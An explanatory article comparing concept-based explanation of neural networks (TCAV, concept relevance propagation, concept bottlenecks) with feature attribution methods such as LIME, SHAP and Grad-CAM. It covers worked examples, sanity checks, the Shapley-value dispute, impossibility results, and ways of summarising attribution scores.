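# Concept-based explanation of neural networks, and how it differs from feature attribution

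## What do feature attribution and concept-based explanation each explain?

Feature attribution and concept-based explanation are two families of methods in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of complex models intelligible to people. Feature attribution gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. The best-known attribution methods are LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. Concept-based explanation works with properties that people have words for, such as "striped" or "has a beak", and measures how the network's internal representations of those properties affect its output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) reserve the word "attribution" for splitting a single prediction into per-feature contributions, and they treat concept methods as a complementary line of research.

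### Inside a zebra classifier

Suppose a network sorts photos into a thousand classes, including "zebra". It receives a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network has a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers, called its activation, from the list before it. If a layer produces *m* numbers, its activation for each photo is a point in an *m*-dimensional space, called the layer's latent space. The final layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which a fixed formula converts into a probability. Most explanation methods for classifiers are designed to explain a logit.

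The properties that can be detected from a network's activations vary by layer. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained simple classifiers on the activations of successive layers to separate pictures that show a given property from pictures that do not. Colours were easy to separate at every layer. For people and objects, accuracy rose in later layers, which is consistent with the usual view that early layers respond to edges and colours and later layers combine these into objects.

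The other tool is the gradient, the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. The gradient of the zebra logit with respect to a pixel shows how the logit would change if that pixel were a little brighter. Because the network is a stack of layers, one can also cut it at any layer and take the gradient with respect to that layer's activation. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues call the part below the cut the encoder and the part above it the head in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026).

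Feature attribution and concept-based explanation can both take the derivative of the same logit for the same photo, but they differ in what they vary. A gradient-based saliency map (a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap) shows how quickly the zebra logit changes as each pixel changes by itself. Kim and colleagues instead move a layer's whole activation a small step along their concept vector, a direction that represents "striped", and measure how quickly the same logit changes. They call this rate the concept sensitivity.

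### Unit and scope

A typical result of feature attribution is "these pixels raised the zebra logit in this photo", while a typical result of a concept method is "stripes raise the zebra logit across zebra photos". The two results differ in their unit of explanation (features or concepts) and in their scope (one photo or a whole class of them). Researchers call an explanation local if it concerns one input and global if it concerns a class, a dataset or the whole model.

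| | One input (local) | A class or dataset (global) |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature** | These pixels raised the zebra logit in this photo. | These pixel positions matter most across the dataset. |
| **Concept** | Stripes raised the zebra logit in this photo. | Stripes raise the zebra logit across zebra photos. |

Published methods cluster on the table's diagonal from top left to bottom right, which makes the two differences easy to confuse, but the other two cells are not empty. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) surveyed work from 2017 to July 2023 and tabulated sixteen entries for concept methods that explain an already trained model. Eleven are purely global, three are both local and global, one is purely local, and one has no scope listed.

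*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces SAGE, a global method that measures how much a model relies on each feature over a whole dataset. It scores a feature by how much the model's errors grow when that feature is removed, averaged over many combinations of the other features. On a network that reads handwritten digits, SAGE scored pixels in the middle of the image as the most important. On a model that classifies subtypes of breast cancer from gene activity, the top-ranked feature was BCL11A, a gene with a known link to an aggressive form of the disease, and the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes also ranked high.

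The gene result is the more informative of the two because a column headed "BCL11A" already means something to an oncologist, so the feature is close to being a concept. A pixel position is meaningful for the digits only because they are centred in the frame. Zebras can appear anywhere in a photo, so a reader would learn almost nothing about them from a dataset-wide score for the pixel at row 90, column 140.

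*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses concepts with local scope to explain a single prediction, made on a photo of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. An ordinary saliency map highlighted the bird's head, chiefly the black eye and a red stripe. It did not show whether the colour or the shape of those parts mattered, or how they compared with the plumage. The researchers then divided the score among the channels of a hidden layer (a channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern at every position in the image). They looked up example images for the channels that contributed most and labelled these channels "dots", "red spot", "black eyes" and so on. The dotted texture, mostly on the bird's torso, was the most relevant concept for this prediction, whereas the heatmap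 alone would have pointed a reader to the head. The labels are the researchers' interpretation of the example images, as they acknowledge.

Achtibat and colleagues describe local methods as showing *where* the important evidence is and global methods as showing *what* the model has learned to encode. This fairly describes common practice, but whether an explanation shows "what" depends more on its unit (input features or concepts) than on its scope (one input or the whole model). Their own method uses concepts to explain a model's output for a single image of a bird.

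The scope of an explanation can also widen while its unit stays the same. Canizales and colleagues first remove concepts from a single image's activation to find the smallest sets that are enough to keep the prediction, or whose removal changes it. For one picture of a ship, "harbour" alone was enough to keep the prediction. They then count how often each set recurs across all the images on which the model behaves in the same way, such as all correctly classified ships. A few short sets covered a large majority of the images. Their work also illustrates that a concept can "raise" a logit, in the sense used in the table above, without being necessary or sufficient for the prediction, and concept sensitivity alone does not show whether it is either.

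### Interpretation as a map between two spaces

Kim and colleagues describe a concept explanation as a translation from a model's terms into human ones. They treat the model's state as a vector in a space Eₘ, whose basis vectors correspond to data such as input features and activations. People, in their account, think in a different space Eₕ, whose basis vectors correspond to an unknown set of human concepts. An interpretation of the model is then a function g: Eₘ → Eₕ. The translation can be imperfect, since g may leave parts of Eₘ unexplained and will never reach every human concept.

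Kim and colleagues use the term "linear interpretability" when g is a linear function. A linear function preserves addition and scaling, so in practice the amount of a concept in an activation can be computed as a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, with the same weights for every input. For example, suppose a layer has only three units and the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0, 0.8). A photo with activation (2, 0, 1) then has a reading of 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Moving any activation half a unit along the vector raises its reading by exactly half a unit, so a single direction can be used for a whole dataset.

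The effect of stripes on the zebra logit can vary from photo to photo because the head of the network, between the chosen layer and the logit, is generally not linear. The same half-unit step may raise the logit a lot in one photo and lower it in another. Kim and colleagues therefore compute concept sensitivity for each photo and report the TCAV score, which is the share of a class's photos in which that sensitivity is positive.

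These concept-based methods assume that networks represent meaningful properties as directions in latent space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Poeta and colleagues describe a method that loosens this assumption, Concept Activation Regions, which represents a concept as a region of latent space whose boundary may be curved. According to Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, this makes the link between the concept and the activations harder to interpret, even though the method was meant to clarify that link.

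The space Eₕ is a metaphor, since nobody has a list of its basis vectors. In practice, researchers specify a concept with a set of example inputs, a label or a phrase, and the choice matters a good deal.

### What counts as a concept

Definitions of "concept" vary. Li's *Detecting Concepts* allows any abstraction, including a colour, an object or an idea. Lee and colleagues define a concept as a notion that can be described in natural language, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear", but note that other authors mean a meaningful region of an image, or a predicate in logic. A workable definition has to cover both properties that people can recognise and name, and recurring patterns in activations that a method presents as such properties.

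Concepts come from three places:

- **A user defines them.** Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and asked which concepts mattered to the class "dumbbell". "Arms" came out ahead of the others, although the network had no class called "arms". This freedom is the main thing a concept vector adds to feature scores. As Li points out, a feature-based explanation can say no more than its list of features allows.
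- **An algorithm discovers them.** It might group similar image fragments, or similar activations, and present each group as a candidate. Nobody has to label anything beforehand, but somebody has to look at the groups afterwards and decide what they show, and some groups may show nothing a person can name.
- **Annotators label them in the training data.** A bird dataset may record the wing colour in each photo as well as the species. Such labels make it possible to build a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the named concepts first and derives its answer from them alone.

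Poeta and colleagues classify concepts slightly differently. Their symbolic concepts are human-defined attributes, supplied by a user or a dataset, and their unsupervised concept bases are the discovered groups. They add prototypes, which are training examples or parts of them (such as a particular hooked beak) that a model stores for comparison, and textual concepts, which are phrases from a written description of a class. In the literature they reviewed, textual concepts occurred only in models built around them. Later work also uses language to explain existing models. Canizales and colleagues obtain a concept vector by passing captions that mention the concept through CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and then translate between CLIP's latent space and that of the classifier they want to explain.

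The same survey sorts concept explanations by what they connect. A class-concept relation links a concept to an output class, as in "a beak counts towards *parrot*" or the zebra statement. A node-concept association links a concept to a unit inside the network. Network Dissection, for instance, compares the image area where a unit is active with the areas that annotators marked for concepts such as "head", and assigns the unit the concept with the best overlap. A concept visualisation highlights the input pixels that best represent the concept. Finding one of these connections does not establish the others. For example, a unit may respond reliably to beaks even though the network's parrot logit hardly depends on that unit.

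The survey's other main division is between post hoc methods, which explain a trained model without changing it, and models with the concepts built in. Post hoc methods suit anyone who already has a working model, and they do not reduce its accuracy. According to Poeta and colleagues, the main drawback of these methods is that they cannot guarantee that the model uses the concepts in the explanation.

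### Stability, faithfulness and use to people

An explanation can be phrased in familiar words and still be wrong, so the evidence on either family has to meet three separate tests.

An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when something that should not matter changes. Feature attribution is known to have difficulty with this. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the features are ranked identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Poeta and colleagues say concept explanations are more stable when the input is perturbed. But this leaves out the choice of example images, a source of variation that feature attribution does not have. Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of images yields a vector.

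Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces what the model computes. It is hard to check because the true answer is usually unknown, so researchers sometimes build a case in which they can estimate it. Kim and colleagues wrote captions into photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, trained networks on them, and then tested the networks on photos without captions. If a network stayed accurate, it must have relied on the picture, and researchers can check whether an explanation agrees. A long-standing concern about concept methods is that they may find only correlations. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, report the objection that a classifier trained separately on a network's activations may detect a property that the network never uses.

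An explanation is useful to people if those who have it understand the model better than those who do not. Asking people whether they found an explanation clear is a poor measure of this. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, observe that explanations may seem more understandable when they match what people already expected, so "stripes" may seem a good explanation of "zebra" whether or not the network relies on stripes. They add that a faithful explanation misleads just as badly if the reader misinterprets it.

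## How do LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM score one prediction?

LIME and SHAP score features by switching some of them off and recording how the model's output changes, so they work on any model one can query. Grad-CAM computes its scores from gradients at a convolutional layer, so it works only on image networks that have such layers.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They reasoned that a simple function may imitate a complicated model well enough in the neighbourhood of one input, even if no simple function imitates it everywhere. LIME fits this simple function, the surrogate, in four steps:

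1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in a photo they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off. A switched-off word disappears. A switched-off patch takes on the average colour of its surroundings.
3. Run the model on every copy, and give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
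4. Fit a linear function to the results, with a penalty for using many parts.

In the notation of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the surrogate has the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

where z′ᵢ is 1 if part *i* is present and 0 if it is switched off. LIME picks the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, π is the closeness weight, L is the weighted squared error between g and f, and Ω is the penalty. The coefficients φᵢ are LIME's scores.

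If LIME gives the patch on a zebra's flank a score of 0.3, restoring that patch raises the surrogate's zebra probability by 0.3, whichever other patches are present. The same holds for the network only as far as the surrogate fits it. If the network's zebra probability rises only when both the flank and the head are visible, the linear surrogate cannot represent this and spreads the joint effect over the two patches. The scores also depend on how the user divides the photo into patches and defines closeness, and since the copies are random, a second run gives somewhat different scores.

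### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory. In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its players: let the players join one at a time, note how much each adds on joining, and average over all the orders in which they could join. In SHAP the players are features and the winnings are the model's output. Feature *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

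The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain *i*. F is the set of all features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*. The second is the change in the model's output when *i* is added to S.

Take a model with two features that outputs 10 with neither, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both.

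| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 | 30 |
| B first, then A | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The scores of 30 and 20 add up to 50, the rise from 10 to 60. Removing A lowers the output by 40, from 60 to 20, which is more than A's score of 30. The difference arises because the two features together add 20 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the Shapley value splits this bonus equally between them. A reader cannot detect the bonus from the scores alone, because a model in which A always adds 30 and B always adds 20 would get the same scores.

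The case for this rule is a uniqueness proof. Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations of the additive form g(z′) above and show that only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

- **Local accuracy.** The scores, plus the starting value φ₀, add up to the model's output for this input.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

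LIME generally violates the first or third of these. In the two-feature case, suppose a LIME user halves a copy's weight for each feature switched off and sets no penalty. The best linear fit then gives A about 33.3 and B about 23.3, and it predicts 57.8 for the full input instead of the model's 60. Lundberg and Lee derived the closeness weights that make the same regression return exactly 30 and 20. Their algorithm, Kernel SHAP, puts infinite weight on the full and empty inputs, which forces the fit to match the model's output on both.

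Calculating SHAP values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of features, and 20 features have over a million subsets. SHAP software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues published Grad-CAM in 2017. It applies to convolutional networks, whose hidden layers produce a stack of small grids, or feature maps. Each map records how strongly one channel responds at each position in the image. Grad-CAM usually takes the last such layer and proceeds as follows:

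1. Compute the gradient of the class logit with respect to every cell of every map.
2. Average the gradients over each map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
4. Replace negative values with zero, and enlarge the result to the size of the photo.

For example, suppose a layer has two 2×2 maps. The gradients of the zebra logit over the first map are 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, which average to 0.5. Over the second map, they are −0.2, −0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, which average to −0.25.

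| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.25 × map 2 | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 8 | −1 | 0 |

The heatmap is bright at the top left, where the channel that favours "zebra" responds strongly and the other channel does not respond. The bottom row counts against "zebra", but the heatmap shows it the same way as a region that has no effect on the answer. The cell values need not add up to the logit, so the value 2 is not a share of it. The heatmap is also coarse. Each cell in a late layer depends on a wide area of the photo, so pixels outside a bright spot may also have contributed to it.

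Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), produces pixel scores that sum to the difference between the photo's logit and a reference image's logit. The user picks the reference image, often a black one, and the method gradually fades it into the photo. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the pixel's change in value from the reference image to the photo.

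### Baselines and shared credit

The black image is an example of a baseline, the reference value that represents a feature's absence. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all need a baseline, and the choice can determine the result. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every pure black pixel a score of zero, because the pixel's value doesn't change along the path. A zebra's black stripes would therefore score zero, however much the network relied on them.

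For tabular data, the usual baseline is an average. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its distance from the mean. Suppose a loan model adds 2 points for each year of employment, and an applicant has five years. If the baseline is the average applicant, who also has five years, the SHAP score is 0. If the baseline is the average approved applicant, who has nine, the score is −8. The model adds the same 10 points for employment in both cases, so a feature can score zero even though the model uses it.

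Correlated features raise a further problem, because knowing one reveals something about the others. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features, but to make the calculation manageable they fill in the unknown features as if these were independent of the known ones. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call the first version "observational" and the second "interventional", and note that practitioners mainly use the second because it is much easier to estimate.

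Observational and interventional SHAP can give different scores even in a simple case. Suppose columns A and B record the same yes-or-no fact, half the rows are "yes", and the model uses only A, outputting 10 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For a "yes" row, the output is 5 above average. Observational SHAP gives each column 2.5, because knowing B is enough to know A. Interventional SHAP gives all 5 to A and 0 to B. An auditor who wants to know which columns the model uses needs the interventional version. But if the model uses postcode and not race, and the two are correlated, interventional SHAP will give race a score of zero, and the auditor may miss the connection.

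### Inputs unlike anything in the data

The interventional calculation for columns A and B also has to run the model on rows where A is "yes" and B is "no", although no such row exists. LIME similarly runs the network on photos with blurred-out patches. These are unlike anything in the network's training data, so its outputs for them may have little to do with how it handles ordinary photos.

Slack and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a classifier from a discriminatory model, a harmless model and a detector. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used for predicting reoffending, the discriminatory model used only race, and the harmless model used only an invented column unrelated to race. The detector had learned to distinguish real rows from the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate. It sent real rows to the discriminatory model and artificial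 rows to the harmless one.

The combined classifier therefore discriminated against nearly all real defendants, while LIME and SHAP mostly queried the harmless part. LIME ranked the invented column first, and race no longer appeared among the top features. The deception worked less well on SHAP, but SHAP still gave the invented column much of the credit. Tests on data about crime rates and credit applicants gave similar results.

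This was deliberate sabotage, and an honest developer's model would contain no such detector. The attack matters most when the model's supplier has a reason to hide something, which is also when an outside auditor would most want an explanation. For an honest developer's model, the attack shows only that good behaviour on artificial inputs doesn't guarantee good behaviour on real ones.

### The randomised-weights check

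A saliency map can look convincing just because it traces the outline of the object. To test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues took trained image classifiers, including a large one trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and replaced their weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. After each step, they compared the new saliency map with the original, by eye and with numerical measures of similarity. A method that explains the network should give a very different map once the learned weights are gone. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

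Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM heatmap. The maps from both methods barely changed when the upper layers were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. The result for integrated gradients was less clear. Its maps still showed the object's outline after randomisation, partly because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values.

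Failing this test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it is only weak evidence in the method's favor, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP.

### The dispute over Shapley values

SHAP's uniqueness proof is only as good as its premises, and a group around Joao Marques-Silva has argued since 2023 that the resulting scores mislead. The group starts from logic. It calls a feature relevant to a prediction if the feature belongs to some minimal set that guarantees the prediction, meaning that the model gives the same answer whatever values the other features take. (The sets that Canizales and colleagues build out of concepts follow the same idea.)

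Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features, each 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the model outputs 1. If feature 1 is 0, the model outputs 1.5 when feature 2 is 1, and −0.5 when feature 2 is 0. Now consider the input where both are 1. Fixing feature 1 guarantees the output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. The SHAP scores suggest the opposite:

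| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 first | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Feature 2 first | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

The starting value of 0.75 is the model's average output over all four inputs. The feature that determines the output gets a score of zero because its two contributions cancel out.

Such cases also occur in larger models. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that for any number of features from four up, there is a yes-or-no function and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. They disclose that NeurIPS rejected the paper that year.

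In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) counted how often an irrelevant feature gets a larger Shapley value, ignoring signs, than a relevant one in two published decision trees. This happened for 151 of 768 inputs (19.7%) in a tree for diagnosing meningitis and 82 of 486 (16.8%) in a tree that sorts ripe fruit from unripe. The inputs are all the possible combinations of feature values, each counted once, so the percentages don't measure how many real patients would get a misleading explanation.

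In the same paper, Huang and Marques-Silva answer objections to the argument. One is that the examples are artificial, and they reply that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory. Another is that SHAP has other versions, which use baselines, and they reply that these versions did even worse in their first experiments.

A more serious objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so they need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that they cannot see what a score could mean if it is zero for the feature that decides the prediction. They also quote earlier advocates of Shapley values, who promised that a feature with no influence would get a score of zero.

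That promise does hold in one sense, though. Feature 2 in the example influences the model, because it changes the output by 2 whenever feature 1 is 0. It just doesn't influence this prediction as long as feature 1 keeps its current value. SHAP divides the difference between this output and the average output among the features, and the average depends on how the model behaves on other inputs. The counterexamples therefore refute the common interpretation that a SHAP score near zero means the feature did not matter to the prediction, but they don't refute the mathematics of SHAP.

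The critics also keep Shapley's rule. Létoffé and colleagues blame the choice of v(S) and propose setting it to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a study of how much each fact in a database contributes to a query's answer, also suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value that might repair SHAP.

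Létoffé and colleagues compared their tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP on eleven datasets, measuring agreement between the tools' top-five rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and 0.70 on another dataset, but only 0.05 and 0 on two others. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is therefore too strong. Low agreement is also expected from tools that define importance differently, and it does not show which definition serves a user better. For complex models, nuSHAP checks its guarantees only against a sample of inputs.

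### What a score allows a user to conclude

People usually consult feature scores to learn something else, such as what would happen if an applicant earned a little more. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, PNAS, 2024) examines whether the scores can answer such questions. Kim is also the first author of the concept-vector work described earlier.

Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Linear means, roughly, that if a model is a sum of simpler functions, its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, which neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, a user who tries to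 infer from the scores how the model responds to small changes to the input may do no better than random guessing.

A score that satisfies completeness doesn't show whether a slight increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. For example, a model with one feature might output 0 at the baseline, where the feature is 0, and 10 at the input, where the feature is 1. Completeness requires the score to equal the difference, 10, whether the output climbs steadily between the two points or climbs to 50 and is falling when it reaches the input. A slight increase in the feature would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second.

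The theorem does not apply if the user knows that the model is simple, for instance linear. It also does not cover Grad-CAM, whose scores are not complete, but that is no evidence that Grad-CAM works. A user with a precise question can often answer it directly by changing the feature and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeated queries of this kind could do better than elaborate attribution methods.

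Günther and colleagues extend the argument to explanations in general. Suppose a user knows the type of model and its prediction for one input. Many functions are consistent with this information. An explanation rules some of them out, and Günther and colleagues call it informative only if the remaining set is less complex than before. They measure complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels (Rademacher complexity).

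For a linear model, the gradient at one point is highly informative because, together with the prediction there, it determines the whole function. If the function is linear except for tiny, steep ripples, the gradient at a point may reflect only a ripple, so it is no longer informative. The gradient is also uninformative if the user knows only that the function is differentiable. SHAP scores are not informative about decision trees in general, but they are informative if the trees are known to be shallow.

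Günther and colleagues conclude that explaining an arbitrarily complex model one input at a time is "doomed to fail for fundamental mathematical reasons". They doubt that current methods could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. They say a developer can avoid this problem either by guaranteeing some property of the model, such as a limit on how sharply its output can change, or by supplying explanations that provably hold for a whole region around the input.

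The results are proved for tabular data, and they use a strict definition that concerns what a person can infer from a single explanation while knowing almost nothing else about the model. A developer who has tested the model extensively starts from a much smaller set of possible functions, so the same SHAP scores may well be informative to them.

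## Why are feature scores hard to summarise for a reader?

A bank that runs SHAP on 10,000 loan applications with 20 columns each gets 200,000 scores. That is too many to read, so anyone who wants to know how the model behaves in general needs a summary, and every summary discards information. Less is lost with tables than with images, because a column means the same thing in every row.

### What a bar chart loses

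The usual summary for a table is a bar chart with one bar per feature. The length of feature *j*'s bar is its mean absolute SHAP value:

Iⱼ = (1/m) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

Here *m* is the number of cases and φᵢⱼ is the score of feature *j* in case *i*. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative scores from cancelling out, but also removes the direction of the effect. Averaging then mixes up how large an effect is with how often it occurs.

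Suppose the bank compares 100 rejected applicants with the average applicant, and three features change their predicted risk as follows:

| Feature | Scores, in risk points | Length of bar | Plain mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 for all 100 | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| B | +2 for 50, −2 for 50 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | +20 for 10, 0 for 90 | 2 | +2 | 6 |

All three bars have the same length, but the features affect applicants differently. A adds a little risk for everyone in the group, B raises risk for half of them and lowers it for the other half, and C is irrelevant to 90 applicants and may have decided the outcome for the other ten. The plain mean distinguishes B from the others but not A from C. The standard deviation separates all three, but many other patterns have the same mean and standard deviation, and adding both measures leaves the reader with three numbers to interpret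 per feature.

### Drawing every score

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) plots all the scores instead of averaging them. In its beeswarm plot, each feature has a row with one dot per case. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP score, its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low, and dots with similar scores pile up. Feature A would appear as one pile at +2, B as two equal piles at −2 and +2, and C as a big pile at 0 with a small one far to the right. The plot therefore preserves the magnitude, prevalence and direction of each effect.

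Lundberg and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts mortality from 79 features, using data on 14,407 people from an American health survey of the early 1970s. The colours showed that the model predicted a higher risk for men than for women. Many medical tests had a long tail to the right, meaning that they had little effect on most people's predicted risk but raised it sharply for a few. Such features have short bars, so a reader of the bar chart would probably overlook them. The rare, large effects always raised the predicted risk, which Lundberg and colleagues take to mean that there are many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long.

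A beeswarm plot is harder to read than a bar chart. The reader has to combine position, thickness and colour, and remember that zero means the average prediction, not zero risk. The plot also doesn't show how features combine, because nothing links one person's dots across the rows. In the mortality model, a blood pressure of 180 added more risk for younger people than for older ones, and the gap between men and women was largest at age 60. Lundberg and colleagues needed further plots to show either pattern, including some that split a score into a feature's own effect and its interactions with other features. With 79 features there are 3,081 possible pairs, so someone has to choose which ones to plot.

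### Adding statistics to the ranking

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ranking and adds a few numbers to it. It selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from them. The table lists each feature's importance next to its regression coefficient, with a confidence interval and a p-value. It also reports the regression's fidelity, which is the share of the variation in the model's output that the regression reproduces, and its stability, which measures how little the coefficients change when the regression is refitted on random resamples of the cases.

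The coefficient gives the direction of a feature's effect, but an important feature may not have a single direction. Suppose the predicted risk depends on the square of a feature whose values lie symmetrically around zero. Very high and very low values then both raise the risk, so the feature's SHAP importance can be large while its coefficient is zero. The zero means only that there is no overall upward or downward trend, but a reader could take it to mean that the feature has no effect.

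The φ-table is designed for models that predict a number, and it is only as informative as a straight-line summary of the model. Its p-values don't account for SHAP having already used the same cases to select the features. It also has no column for prevalence, so a reader would still not learn that feature C mattered to only ten applicants.

### Images and text have no fixed columns

All these summaries compare scores within a column, but a pixel that shows a stripe in one zebra photo may show grass in the next. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe a network that identified ships by the wheelhouse in some photos and by the sails or the bow in others. When they averaged the heatmaps, the most important region was the centre of the image, which reflects how people frame photos of ships.

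Text is an intermediate case. The fifth word differs from review to review, but "refund" means roughly the same thing wherever it occurs, so one can add up scores by word. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A list of words can reveal this flaw because the classifier relied on individual words. Such a list would be much less useful if the classifier responded to sarcasm or to a contradiction between two sentences.

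With images, the reader has to work out what the bright regions in many heatmaps have in common. Suppose the maps highlight the flank of one zebra, the neck of another and the legs of a third. The network may be responding to stripes, but the maps are equally consistent with short hair or strong contrast between black and white. The reader has to choose between these concepts, and the scores don't show whether the choice is right.

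Some properties of an image don't have a location. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos as "retro". No set of LIME's patches can show that the model relied on the tone of the whole photo.

### Choosing which cases to show

If people have to study individual explanations, it helps to choose them well. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin assume that a reader has the patience for *B* explanations, and they propose an algorithm called submodular pick to select them. It starts from a table W with a row for each case and a column for each word, filled with the absolute values of LIME's scores. The importance of word *j* is

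Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

and the coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. Finding the set with the best coverage is computationally intractable for large datasets, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the case that increases coverage the most. This is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. In a toy example with five documents and five words, it picks the second document and skips the third, whose words the reader has already seen. It then adds the fifth, and the two chosen documents cover every word but one.

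The method avoids repetition, but it shares a weakness with the bar chart. Because W contains absolute values, features A, B and C would all have the same importance, √200 ≈ 14.1. A word also counts as covered once it appears in one explanation, so if it counted towards "atheism" in one post and against it in another, the reader may see only one of these effects. For images, the columns of W would have to stand for something comparable across photos, such as the colours of the patches, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin leave this to future work.

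### Grouping similar heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues sort the heatmaps into groups before anyone looks at them. Their method, SpRAy, computes a heatmap for every image of a class and then runs a clustering algorithm that puts similar maps together. They tested it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photos. One of their two models was a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that doesn't use a deep network. SpRAy found four strategies behind its "horse" predictions:

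- a horse with its rider
- a source tag in photos in portrait format
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding
- a source tag in photos in landscape format

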